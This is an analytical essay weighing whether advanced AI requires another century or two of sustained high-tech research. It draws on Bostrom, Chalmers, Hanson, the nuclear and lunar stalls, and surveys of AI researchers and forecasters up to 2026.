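# Does advanced AI depend on another century or two of thriving high-tech civilisation?

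## What the claim says

One view is that people will build machines as capable as themselves only if a technologically advanced society keeps doing research for a long time yet, perhaps another century or two. On this view, a civilisation that falters too early will never build them. The question belongs both to artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting and to the much older study of why societies grow, stall and collapse.

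AI became an organised field in 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and others met for a workshop at Dartmouth College. Wolf Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, traces the field's ambition to McCarthy's conjecture there that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Whether that project needs a long spell of prosperity matters to both sides of the argument over AI. People who fear AI might welcome a long slump as a reprieve. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay for people who give great weight to the far future, raises the concern that a society which never develops AI may forfeit some very good futures.

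### The machines and what their makers need

Advanced AI means machines that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Writers more often use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but disagree on what it covers. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) complained that people apply it to everything from an effectively omniscient computer to a chatbot that usually gets its facts right. Tivy's definition includes open-ended research and independent action in the world. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) require the machine to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A superhuman machine that costs more to run than human workers would fail their test, though it would plainly be advanced AI.

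Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when employers could fully automate every occupation. Although these definitions sound similar, respondents expect full automation much later, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which milestone it refers to.

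The research base is everything that AI research uses: people, institutions, money, chips, energy and supply chains. It extends well beyond AI laboratories. Tivy recalls that researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks in the late 1980s, but that the approach mostly stagnated until they ran it on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed largely for video games. Until then, the researchers had lacked compute, the quantity of calculation available to train and run AI systems.

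### Three claims in one

The view combines three claims:

- The necessity claim: nobody will build advanced AI unless the research base keeps working until they finish.
- The sufficiency claim: if the research base keeps working, somebody will eventually build advanced AI.
- The duration claim: the research base has to keep working for another century or two.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. An engineer might think AI research is hopeless without chip factories and power stations, but suspect that machines will never match human judgement, however long the work goes on. She would accept the necessity claim but reject the sufficiency and duration claims.

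A programmer, by contrast, might hold only the sufficiency claim. He might feel sure that continued research will succeed within ten years, but also think that a few enthusiasts with published papers and second-hand computers could finish the job after the laboratories closed. Tivy allows for something somewhat similar when he writes that the right person in a basement could publish a working design tomorrow, although that person would still rely on a world full of chips and electricity.

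The duration claim is harder to isolate, because the words "has to keep working" already include part of the necessity claim. The estimate that a century or two of research remains can stand by itself. A historian might accept that estimate but think that several civilisations could share the work, with dark ages in between, and doubt that they would succeed even then.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a general form of the sufficiency claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It covers all important capabilities and applies only if research efforts do not effectively cease. He also explains why someone can believe a technology will eventually arrive without knowing when. Similarly, it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

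Most people who forecast AI today would probably accept something close to the necessity and sufficiency claims, but they disagree with the century-or-two view about how long advanced AI will take. Even the philosopher Toby Ord, who stresses how little anyone knows, gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin.

### Thriving and surviving

A civilisation must do more than survive to count as thriving. A society can keep its machines running for generations, training mechanics and replacing worn parts, without designing better ones. Most societies have lived roughly like that. Bostrom observes that for most of human history technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. He quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who found plenty of dynastic ambition in the papyri and clay tablets of the first kingdoms, but no sign that their writers expected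 the material conditions of life to change.

Research needs people and money left over after the upkeep of what already exists, and even a rich society may spend that surplus on something else. One reader who replied to *Against AGI Timelines*, another of Landau-Taylor's essays, remarked that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun would weep at how little spaceflight has progressed, and blamed the lack of near-term profit. Progress was slow even though nothing had collapsed and rockets still flew. The same reader thought that AGI probably does offer near-term profit, which is a reason to expect investors to keep paying for the work. Their willingness to pay is also part of the research base.

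A society can fall short of thriving in several ways. In stagnation, technology stops or nearly stops advancing, but society keeps what it has. Bostrom calls this kind of future a plateau. A stagnant society could keep making the chips it already knows how to make and running its existing AI systems. In decline, output, population or institutional capacity shrinks over decades, leaving each generation with fewer resources for research.

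Collapse is a large, lasting loss of the capacities that sustain industrial society, whether or not recovery follows. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Landau-Taylor discusses Olaf Stapledon's 1930 novel *Last and First Men*, in which a world state disintegrates when its coal runs out and a new civilisation emerges only after a hundred thousand years. Landau-Taylor doubts most prophecies of doom, but he grants that if the coal had run out in the 1860s, industry would have stopped long before anyone could build a solar panel or a fission reactor. This is the necessity claim applied to energy, because people could reach the later technology only if the earlier one lasted long enough.

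When one region collapsed in the past, others could carry on. In *The collapse of complex societies*, Butterick quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's judgement that the next collapse will be global, because no nation can now collapse alone. If Tainter is right, there would be no untouched region to continue AI research.

The "thriving" that AI research needs may be only that of the research base and whatever supports it, which is a weaker requirement than general social health. Landau-Taylor thinks that American institutions have been losing competence for a long time. In his view, an Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than an Obama administration, and an Obama administration better than a Biden one. Yet he also credits entrepreneurs of the past decade or so with the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime. If he is right on both counts,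 a research base can flourish, at least for a while, in a society that is getting worse at many other things.

### Can anyone put a date on it?

Landau-Taylor has argued repeatedly that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. He summed up *Against AGI Timelines* in a tweet, saying the history of technology shows that "you can't time things like this." In his 2025 essay, he accepts that there are consistent philosophical arguments that AGI is possible, but says they don't show when it will arrive. He argues that forecasters rely instead on the intuitions of technologists, chiefly those who already agree with them, and that this type of reasoning has not predicted earlier breakthroughs. In his view, stating the forecast as a probability distribution does not help, because the forecaster still needs reasons for choosing that distribution.

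He returned to the point in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, where he accuses forecasters of going straight from "possible in principle" to "happening soon" and hiding that step inside elaborate models. One of his examples is a 2020 report by the analyst Ajeya Cotra, who conceded that she had modelled a relatively unrealistic path to powerful AI because it was simpler to analyse.

Landau-Taylor also believes that societies go through cycles of brief competence and long decay, and he sees no reason to expect AGI in this cycle rather than the next one, or twenty cycles from now. That does not fit well with the idea of a single thriving stretch of a century or two. Twenty cycles would include many periods of decay, so he seems to assume that research either survives them or starts again afterwards.

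Tivy is equally agnostic about dates, but he is more confident that AGI is possible and that present-day engineers could build it once somebody has the missing ideas. He compares the situation to that of the people who made the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device from an ancient Greek shipwreck that computed the positions of the planets. They may have dreamed of a clockwork mind, but they had no powerful computers and probably no calculus or probability theory. People now have most of what the Greeks lacked, but they may be missing something else, and nobody can predict when it will be found without knowing what it is. Tivy thinks the field could be very close or could stagnate for another twenty years. He is much more certain that all existing software relies on people and would be lost if their culture collapsed.

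One reader of *Against AGI Timelines* objected that ignorance supports late dates no more than early ones, so believers in early AGI don't have to overturn a default forecast that puts most of its weight more than ten years out. Another pointed out that the people who made overoptimistic predictions in the past had no robust public systems to go on, detailed benchmarks of human performance, long record of steady gains or very large budgets. Both replies are fair. Landau-Taylor has a good case against confident dates, but that doesn't make the evidence worthless. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, and on his account a forecaster who can rule out even one scenario has predicted something.

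*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives estimates from Metaculus, an online forecasting community. In 2021 its members expected the first truly general AI in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. A forecast that moves sixteen years in two years is a poor guide, much as Landau-Taylor would predict. But both changes were towards earlier dates, so they don't support treating uncertainty as a reason to expect a long wait.

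This agnosticism doesn't support the claim about duration. If nobody can predict when advanced AI will arrive, nobody can know that it needs another century or two, and neither Landau-Taylor nor Tivy claims to know this. The phrase "a century or several centuries" in Landau-Taylor's 2025 essay is his guess at how long it would take to engineer much more intelligent humans, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wants done before anyone resumes AI research.

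The economist Robin Hanson's estimate is much closer to a century or two. Asya Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with a colleague, reported that he thought human-level AI was "a century, perhaps multiple centuries away", whereas she said AI researchers put it at about fifty years. She suspected that this gap explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk. The notes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* support her suspicion, since they record his view that AI was still too distant for efforts to build up a field of safety research to be useful.

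Hanson later gave a date, 2150, in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* In 1983 he read about dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that human-level machines must be near, left graduate school in physics and spent nine years in AI research. He now says that he was quite wrong, that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far away human-level AI is. That last point is as good a reason to distrust 2150 as it is to distrust shorter forecasts.

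A date like 2150 is also ambiguous, because the timeline behind it may be conditional or unconditional. A conditional timeline is a forecast of when AI will arrive if nothing seriously disrupts research. An unconditional timeline also includes the chance of such a disruption, so it generally puts the arrival later and gives a higher probability that AI never arrives. Forecasters can express the chance of disruption as a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. The distinction matters for Hanson because in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he predicts that a shrinking world economy will nearly halt innovation for centuries, and he thinks it will be hard to build human-level AI before then.

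## Whether continued research is bound to produce advanced AI

The sufficiency claim must be judged separately from the chance of interruption. The philosophers Bostrom and David Chalmers have stated versions of it precisely enough for others to criticise.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom first circulated the Technological Completion Conjecture in a 2007 draft. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

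Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, so his conjecture can't be used to predict machine intelligence until someone has shown that machine intelligence is possible. The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so it applies whether AI comes from neural networks, a copied brain or an untried method.

The "if" clause covers science and technology as a whole, not just AI research. Bostrom expects people to eventually reach even a neglected capability, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route take very little effort. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box of finite size. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills. On this view, even if governments severely underfunded AI research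 for decades, people would still develop AI, provided that chip designers and neuroscientists kept working. Bostrom doesn't say how little research counts as having "effectively" ceased, so it is unclear whether the condition would hold during a centuries-long near-halt like the one Hanson predicts.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways, so it is not a tautology. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continued. He accepts that someone might find the general idea plausible but doubt that it is strictly true and look for exceptions.

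### Could it be too hard?

If building advanced AI consists of many steps, each of them feasible, it will take a long time but people can finish it. Bostrom thinks difficulty could block a technology forever only if the technology required enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, and that engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts.

Advanced AI doesn't look much like that. Tivy observes that natural intelligence is somewhat random and only useful on average, so a program can outdo people without being perfect. And machine learning works largely by trial and error.

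Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, offers two arguments that AI is within reach. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, a lower bar than advanced AI. The first argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it (simulate it closely), and that a good enough emulation would behave roughly as a person does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

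The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could build those processes into an artificial system. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical helps produce human behaviour. He sees little evidence for it, but does not regard the matter as settled.

The evolutionary argument has fared worse. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. Creatures able to consider the question exist only where intelligence did evolve, so their existence is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, thought this worry serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

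Brain emulation is a good answer to the idea that AI is too hard to build no matter how long people try. Every human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and researchers can study it for as long as they like. But this has no bearing on whether anyone will choose to build a machine version.

### Chalmers's proviso

Chalmers allows for such choices by adding a proviso. His premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters", where "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using the capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He names four sorts:

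- disasters, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously;
- shortages of energy, money or other resources;
- disinclination, if most people turn out not to want such machines;
- active prevention, perhaps by legal, financial or military means.

Chalmers calls disasters and shortages "situational defeaters", and he calls disinclination and prevention "motivational defeaters". He thinks the motivational kind is more likely, though he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the consensus among cadets and staff was that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

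The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and was scathing about the proviso. He reported on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers had explained defeaters as almost anything that people or nature could do to obstruct AI. Pigliucci wrote that the argument then amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)."

That was a fair complaint about the talk as he describes it. But in the published paper, Chalmers explicitly refuses to define a defeater as anything that would prevent the outcome, because the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. Under his definition, he would be wrong if a rich and peaceful society wanted AI badly, worked on it for five hundred years and still failed. Prinz (2013), commenting on the paper, accepted that the claim has substance, but noted that the likelihood of superintelligence then depends on the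 likelihood of defeaters. Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

A weakness remains, which Chalmers mentions in a footnote. If AI turned out to need more energy than any society could spare, it would be hard to say whether the shortage had kept people from using a capacity or whether they had never had it. Chalmers says the distinction does not matter much for his purposes. It matters more for the sufficiency claim, because a determined believer could blame almost any failure on a lack of resources.

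Chalmers and Bostrom also make different claims. If humanity permanently refused to build AI but continued the rest of science, Bostrom's conjecture would be false, whereas Chalmers could point to a motivational defeater. If people tried steadily to build AI and succeeded only after five thousand years, that would refute Chalmers's claim but not Bostrom's.

### Stopping short

Bostrom considers whether civilisation might settle on a permanent plateau, a scenario he treats separately from repeated collapse. Society would then stay below what he calls a posthuman condition, a level of technological or economic development that would radically change human life. AI is one way to reach that level, and biotechnology and nanotechnology are others.

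Bostrom finds it implausible that technology will freeze near its present level, since the last six generations have seen the fastest change on record. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100 than when he was writing. He considers a plateau after further growth more plausible, but cannot find a convincing cause for a permanent one. Physical law appears to permit AI and the other technologies that would end a plateau, so technical difficulty would have to block all of them to make it permanent.

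The remaining explanation is that people decide to stop, or drift into institutions and attitudes that stop them. Their reluctance would have to be strong enough to overcome the momentum of innovation. The halt would have to bind every country and underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. People would also have to maintain it without tools such as mind control or intensive global surveillance, since those might change human life so much that the plateau ended anyway.

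These are heavy demands, but some of them don't apply if the question is only about AI. A society can do without advanced AI and still keep its biotechnology, its nanotechnology and as much surveillance as it likes. Bostrom himself suggests that a very stable, heavily surveilled political system might preserve the status quo. So his case against a plateau is stronger than his case against a world that never builds advanced AI. In either case the refusal has to be permanent, because even a three-hundred-year ban only delays AI if somebody builds it afterward.

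### Nuclear power and Moon flight

Nobody has observed a society's refusal of a technology that lasted ten thousand years, but there are several examples of refusal from the past half-century. Nuclear power is the most commonly cited.

Hanson used nuclear energy as an example in an argument about pausing AI. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that pessimists have often blocked big changes, at least in some large region for a time, and typically indefinitely. When a reader asked which changes he meant, he replied in the comments that nuclear energy is "the classic example". A reader responded with a list of operating reactors that he had got from an AI search tool and not checked: 94 in the United States, 63 in China, 57 in France and more elsewhere. Hanson answered that the potential had been vastly larger. The reader objected that the same is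 true of most technologies, including trains and antibiotics, and asked whether nuclear power had really been blocked or just not used to its potential.

The reader was right that hundreds of reactors are running. Grout (2026), in *Global Nuclear Power Fleet*, counts 439 in service at the end of October 2026, including some in long-term suspension. But the industry did stall, so "stunted" would be a better word than "blocked". The world's reactors generated only about 1.5% more electricity in 2025 than in 2006, and outside China they generated less than they had ten years earlier, according to *Kina podigla globalnu proizvodnju nuklearne energije na rekordni nivo*, an article in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition.

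Outcomes also varied greatly between countries. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), an AI Impacts case study, Jeffrey Heninger found that France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed all its plants after a referendum in 1987. In the United States, regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while construction was under way. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. As of 2023, American utilities had completed no reactors started after 1978, except for two begun in 2013.

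Crewed Moon flight stopped more completely. After Apollo 17 left lunar orbit in December 1972, no crew went near the Moon for more than 53 years (Warren, 2026, *Artemis II returns humanity to the Moon with launch on Wednesday evening*). NASA turned to the Space Shuttle, which flew only in low Earth orbit. In April 2026 four astronauts made a ten-day loop around the Moon (Drake, 2026, *NASA's Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*). They did not land, and NASA aims to land a crew in 2028. Over those 53 years the United States grew much richer and technology advanced in many fields, but going back to the Moon still required a new rocket and a new capsule.

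Neither case refutes Bostrom's conjecture, because people did obtain nuclear power and the ability to fly to the Moon, and Bostrom says that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. The two cases do undermine the looser belief that a useful or glorious technology will keep advancing once it exists.

Technologies that nobody ever developed are a better test. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), Heninger lists several, including Project Orion, a proposal to propel spacecraft with nuclear explosions. Opposition from scientists and activists has also held back research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Heninger concludes that societies can stop work in one field while the rest of technology advances, but he concedes that most of the worldwide pauses he studied have lasted only about fifty years. Bostrom could reply that fifty years is too short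 to settle the matter. Because he could say the same after five hundred, history can make the conjecture look less likely but can never refute it.

### When every step pays

AI differs from these cases in who pays and who profits. Congress pays for American Moon flights, and Observer's *Four Astronauts, One Giant Test* (2026) gives a projected cost of about $93 billion for the Artemis programme through fiscal 2025. Nuclear power earns money, but much of its benefit is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats this difficulty in capturing value as the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation. It also predicts that companies will capture the value of AI more easily.

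Companies are building data centres as if continued research will produce advanced AI. Yeni Alanya's *Yapay zeka veri merkezleri nükleer inşaatı rekor kırdı* (2026), a Turkish news report, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is as much as all of China's reactors generated that year. The agency expects data centres' electricity use to nearly double by 2030.

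AI companies can also make money before they reach advanced AI. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares compare them to climbers on a ladder in the dark, in a passage quoted in the forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everybody, and nobody knows where the top is. Whatever one thinks of the top rung, the money available along the way makes disinclination a weaker obstacle for AI than it was for Moon flight, which offered little money at the intermediate stages.

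Demand of this sort may even revive a stalled technology. The Turkish report gives AI as the main reason for a surge in reactor construction, with 79 reactors under way in October 2026, the most since 1986. That explanation looks too simple, because China and Russia had reasons to build reactors that were unrelated to AI. Their nuclear industries were behind all but one of the 52 reactors begun between 2020 and 2025, according to LB.ua's *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026), a Ukrainian article on an annual survey of the industry.

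Fear can also outweigh a strong incentive. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany later closed all 17 of its plants, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). An AI disaster might turn voters and governments against AI in the same way, but it would stop AI permanently only if nearly all of them turned against it and stayed opposed. The profit motive also doesn't prevent Chalmers's situational defeaters, and it would stop driving research forward if several successive advances failed to make money.

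None of this makes advanced AI inevitable, but if research and funding continue, a permanent failure to build it would need a special explanation, and those offered so far are weak. This doesn't tell us when it would arrive, because nobody has measured how much research it requires. Bostrom asks people who doubt that a difficult technology will ever come whether they mean not in 50 years, not in 200 or not in 10,000, and the conjecture is equally compatible with all three. Chalmers does set a limit of centuries, but he stipulates it, and he calls his own figures for how long brain emulation might take "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

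## How many more years of research advanced AI needs

Nobody can measure how much research remains before advanced AI, but people who have worked in the field for decades have some impression of how far it has come. Hanson based his estimate of a century or more on those impressions. Larger surveys and the last two years of progress now make that estimate look far too long, at least for machines that do intellectual work.

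### Hanson's extrapolation

In 2012, almost twenty years after leaving AI research, Hanson presented a paper at UAI, a conference on probability in AI. The most impressive system he saw there wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true and said 8% described a salient event in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over the previous twenty years AI had come 5 to 10% of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

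If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and keeps up the same pace, the whole distance takes 20/f years. That makes 200 years at 10%, with 180 remaining, or 400 years at 5%, with 380 remaining. Hanson concluded that, if the pace stayed the same, there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". The lower end was optimistic about AI, since a wait of only one century would require the field to have come about 17% of the way.

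Over the next five years he put the same question to other specialists he met at talks and workshops. He asked them to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because researchers looking back can redefine a field around whatever went well. The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) already outperformed people twenty years earlier.

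Hanson collected about fifteen answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converted them into dates and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives this figure, because 5% progress in twenty years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

### Big jumps and small steps

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson still expected a long wait, and he added an argument about what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. If the average wait is 200 years and AI could arrive in a single leap at any moment, it would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, including next year. If it will instead accumulate from thousands of small improvements, it will take roughly 200 years, perhaps 10% more or less, and could not arrive next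 year.

Hanson thinks innovation mostly works in the second way. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly, and the most cited papers in any academic field account for a small share of its citations. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was something of a jump, but thought computing had seen similar jumps throughout the previous seventy years.

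Hanson also knew that AI researchers, when asked directly, usually said advanced AI was forty or fifty years away. He didn't believe them, because they gave much later dates when asked about jobs. His explanation comes from construal-level theory in psychology, which says that people thinking about something distant and abstract become confident in simple theories and neglect messy details. He trusts a specialist's answer about her own last twenty years more, because she knows those details.

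This is a reasonable worry about direct forecasts. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* also notes that people who say when their own project will be finished tend to be badly overoptimistic. But it suggests that the way Hanson gathered his results could explain them. His sample was tiny and may have come from slow subfields. He also collected the answers in conversation, and they agreed with his own view, so he may have led people to be modest or to agree with him.

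### Where the extrapolation went wrong

In a 2016 survey, a larger group of machine learning researchers answered Hanson's question. According to AI Impacts, the 107 usable answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure. Hanson suggested looking only at people with at least twenty years in their subfield, as he had done. The answers from the eight people with that much experience implied 142 years, while those from people with less than ten years' experience implied 24.

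More experience may not have made respondents better judges of future progress. Two-thirds of them said that progress was speeding up, and if it was, a long career would be a poor guide, because it includes the earlier slow years as well as the recent fast ones.

If progress accelerates, the estimate is much shorter. A field that came 5% of the way to human level between 1992 and 2012, with its pace doubling every decade, would cover about 7% more by 2022, another 13% by 2032 and another 27% by 2042. It would reach human level in about 2051, 39 years after 2012, compared with 380 years at a constant pace.

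Some of Hanson's later respondents said progress had recently sped up. David Kelley, who worked on big data analysis, told him in 2015 that he had seen acceleration only in the previous two or three years. In 2016 Henry Kautz reported noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault reported the same in robotics. Hanson had asked about average progress over twenty years, which was becoming a poor summary of the pace.

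The other weak point is the assumption that each subfield has to progress separately. To get a date, AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This fits Hanson's belief that intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. Language models are strong evidence against that belief. Engineers train one network mainly to predict text, and it can then translate, answer questions, write programs and explain its answers, all of which used to be separate research problems. An improvement to the general method therefore advances many subfields at once.

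Hanson could still defend his calculation, because it assumed "current rates of progress" and those rates then changed. It may even prove a fair forecast for some subfields, such as robotic grasping, which has had no breakthrough comparable to the language model. But as a forecast for intellectual work in general, 2392 already looks clearly wrong in 2026. Answers to the same question also no longer imply long waits. In a 2023 survey, the median answer implied human-level performance in the respondent's own area within 19 years, even if progress does not accelerate.

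### What AI researchers expect

That survey belongs to a series that began in 2016. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors describe the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences to say when HLMI would be feasible. They asked respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage, and to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

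Half of the respondents, chosen at random, named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within each of three set periods. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The question format made a large difference. In 2023, the people who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

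The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast reached 50%. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. The figures for that round here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey year | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
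| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, also gave 2060. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and within a year the forecast date was thirteen years earlier.

These are the opinions of the people who replied. The reply rate was 17% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2024 it was 10%, and Portfolio adds that the sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the organisers found respondents. People who work on the newest systems were therefore less likely to be invited.

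*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the jump to 2047 came from real evidence or from an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. The latest answers fall in that range, at 24 years in 2023 and 18 in 2024, but the answers in 2016 and 2022 did not. Researchers who placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016 were not following that tendency then, so something must have changed their minds.

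Researchers don't seem to have based the new date much on their forecasts for narrower milestones. Grace and colleagues report that, of the 18 such milestones in the 2016 survey, respondents in the later surveys put 15 further into the future than their predecessors had and only three closer, even though the overall HLMI date moved earlier.

### Seventy years between two similar questions

The last column of the table is the best support for the duration claim in any survey of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives the median answers on full automation of labour as a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. The 50% and 90% timeframes match the "century or two" almost exactly, and the answers came from several hundred working researchers, so the idea was not eccentric ten years ago.

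Yet their forecast for full automation is very hard to reconcile with their answers on HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, because a job is made of tasks. Both questions ask about feasibility, so slow adoption shouldn't separate the answers. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the 2023 forecasts placed it 69 years later.

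Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two forecasts are 69 years apart, but they point out some differences between the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a bomb disposal officer will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but this could explain most of the gap only if they considered disruption extremely likely.

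Hanson would say the later date is the better estimate, because the concrete question reminds people of the messy details. That may be right for physical jobs, but concrete questions can also mislead. People asked about surgeons may think about hospital regulators and nervous patients, although they are instructed not to. They may also judge the machine against the hardest occupation they can imagine and forget that it would arrive when machines already do most research.

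Different people answered the two questions, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats both sets of answers as noisy estimates of the same event. It estimates a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is wide partly because the two sets of answers differ, and pooling them doesn't show which group understood its question better.

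### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. It also has separate groups for members of the public and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, using a stricter definition than most. A commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

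In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI has arrived. If that happens, the median expert's date for its arrival is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the medians may belong to different people. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

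The panel's answers were already becoming outdated by the autumn. The experts had also predicted how long the software tasks that an AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year, measured by the time human experts take to do them. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. AI had almost reached that length with more than seven months to go. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

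The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean, roughly, an AI so good at AI research that a company would choose it, working alone, over the world's best human team working without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 range from 35 to 65%.

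They reached these dates in several ways. They extended recent trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI already does, along a straight line or simple curve, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. They also kept only the simulated futures from their main model that matched a new METR estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research, which gave a median of February 2027.

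There are reasons to be cautious about that last result. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%. Such an unlikely result could mean that the evidence is unusually important or that the model is wrong, and the group says it could not work out exactly where the model had failed. The group also published quickly and warned of possible errors.

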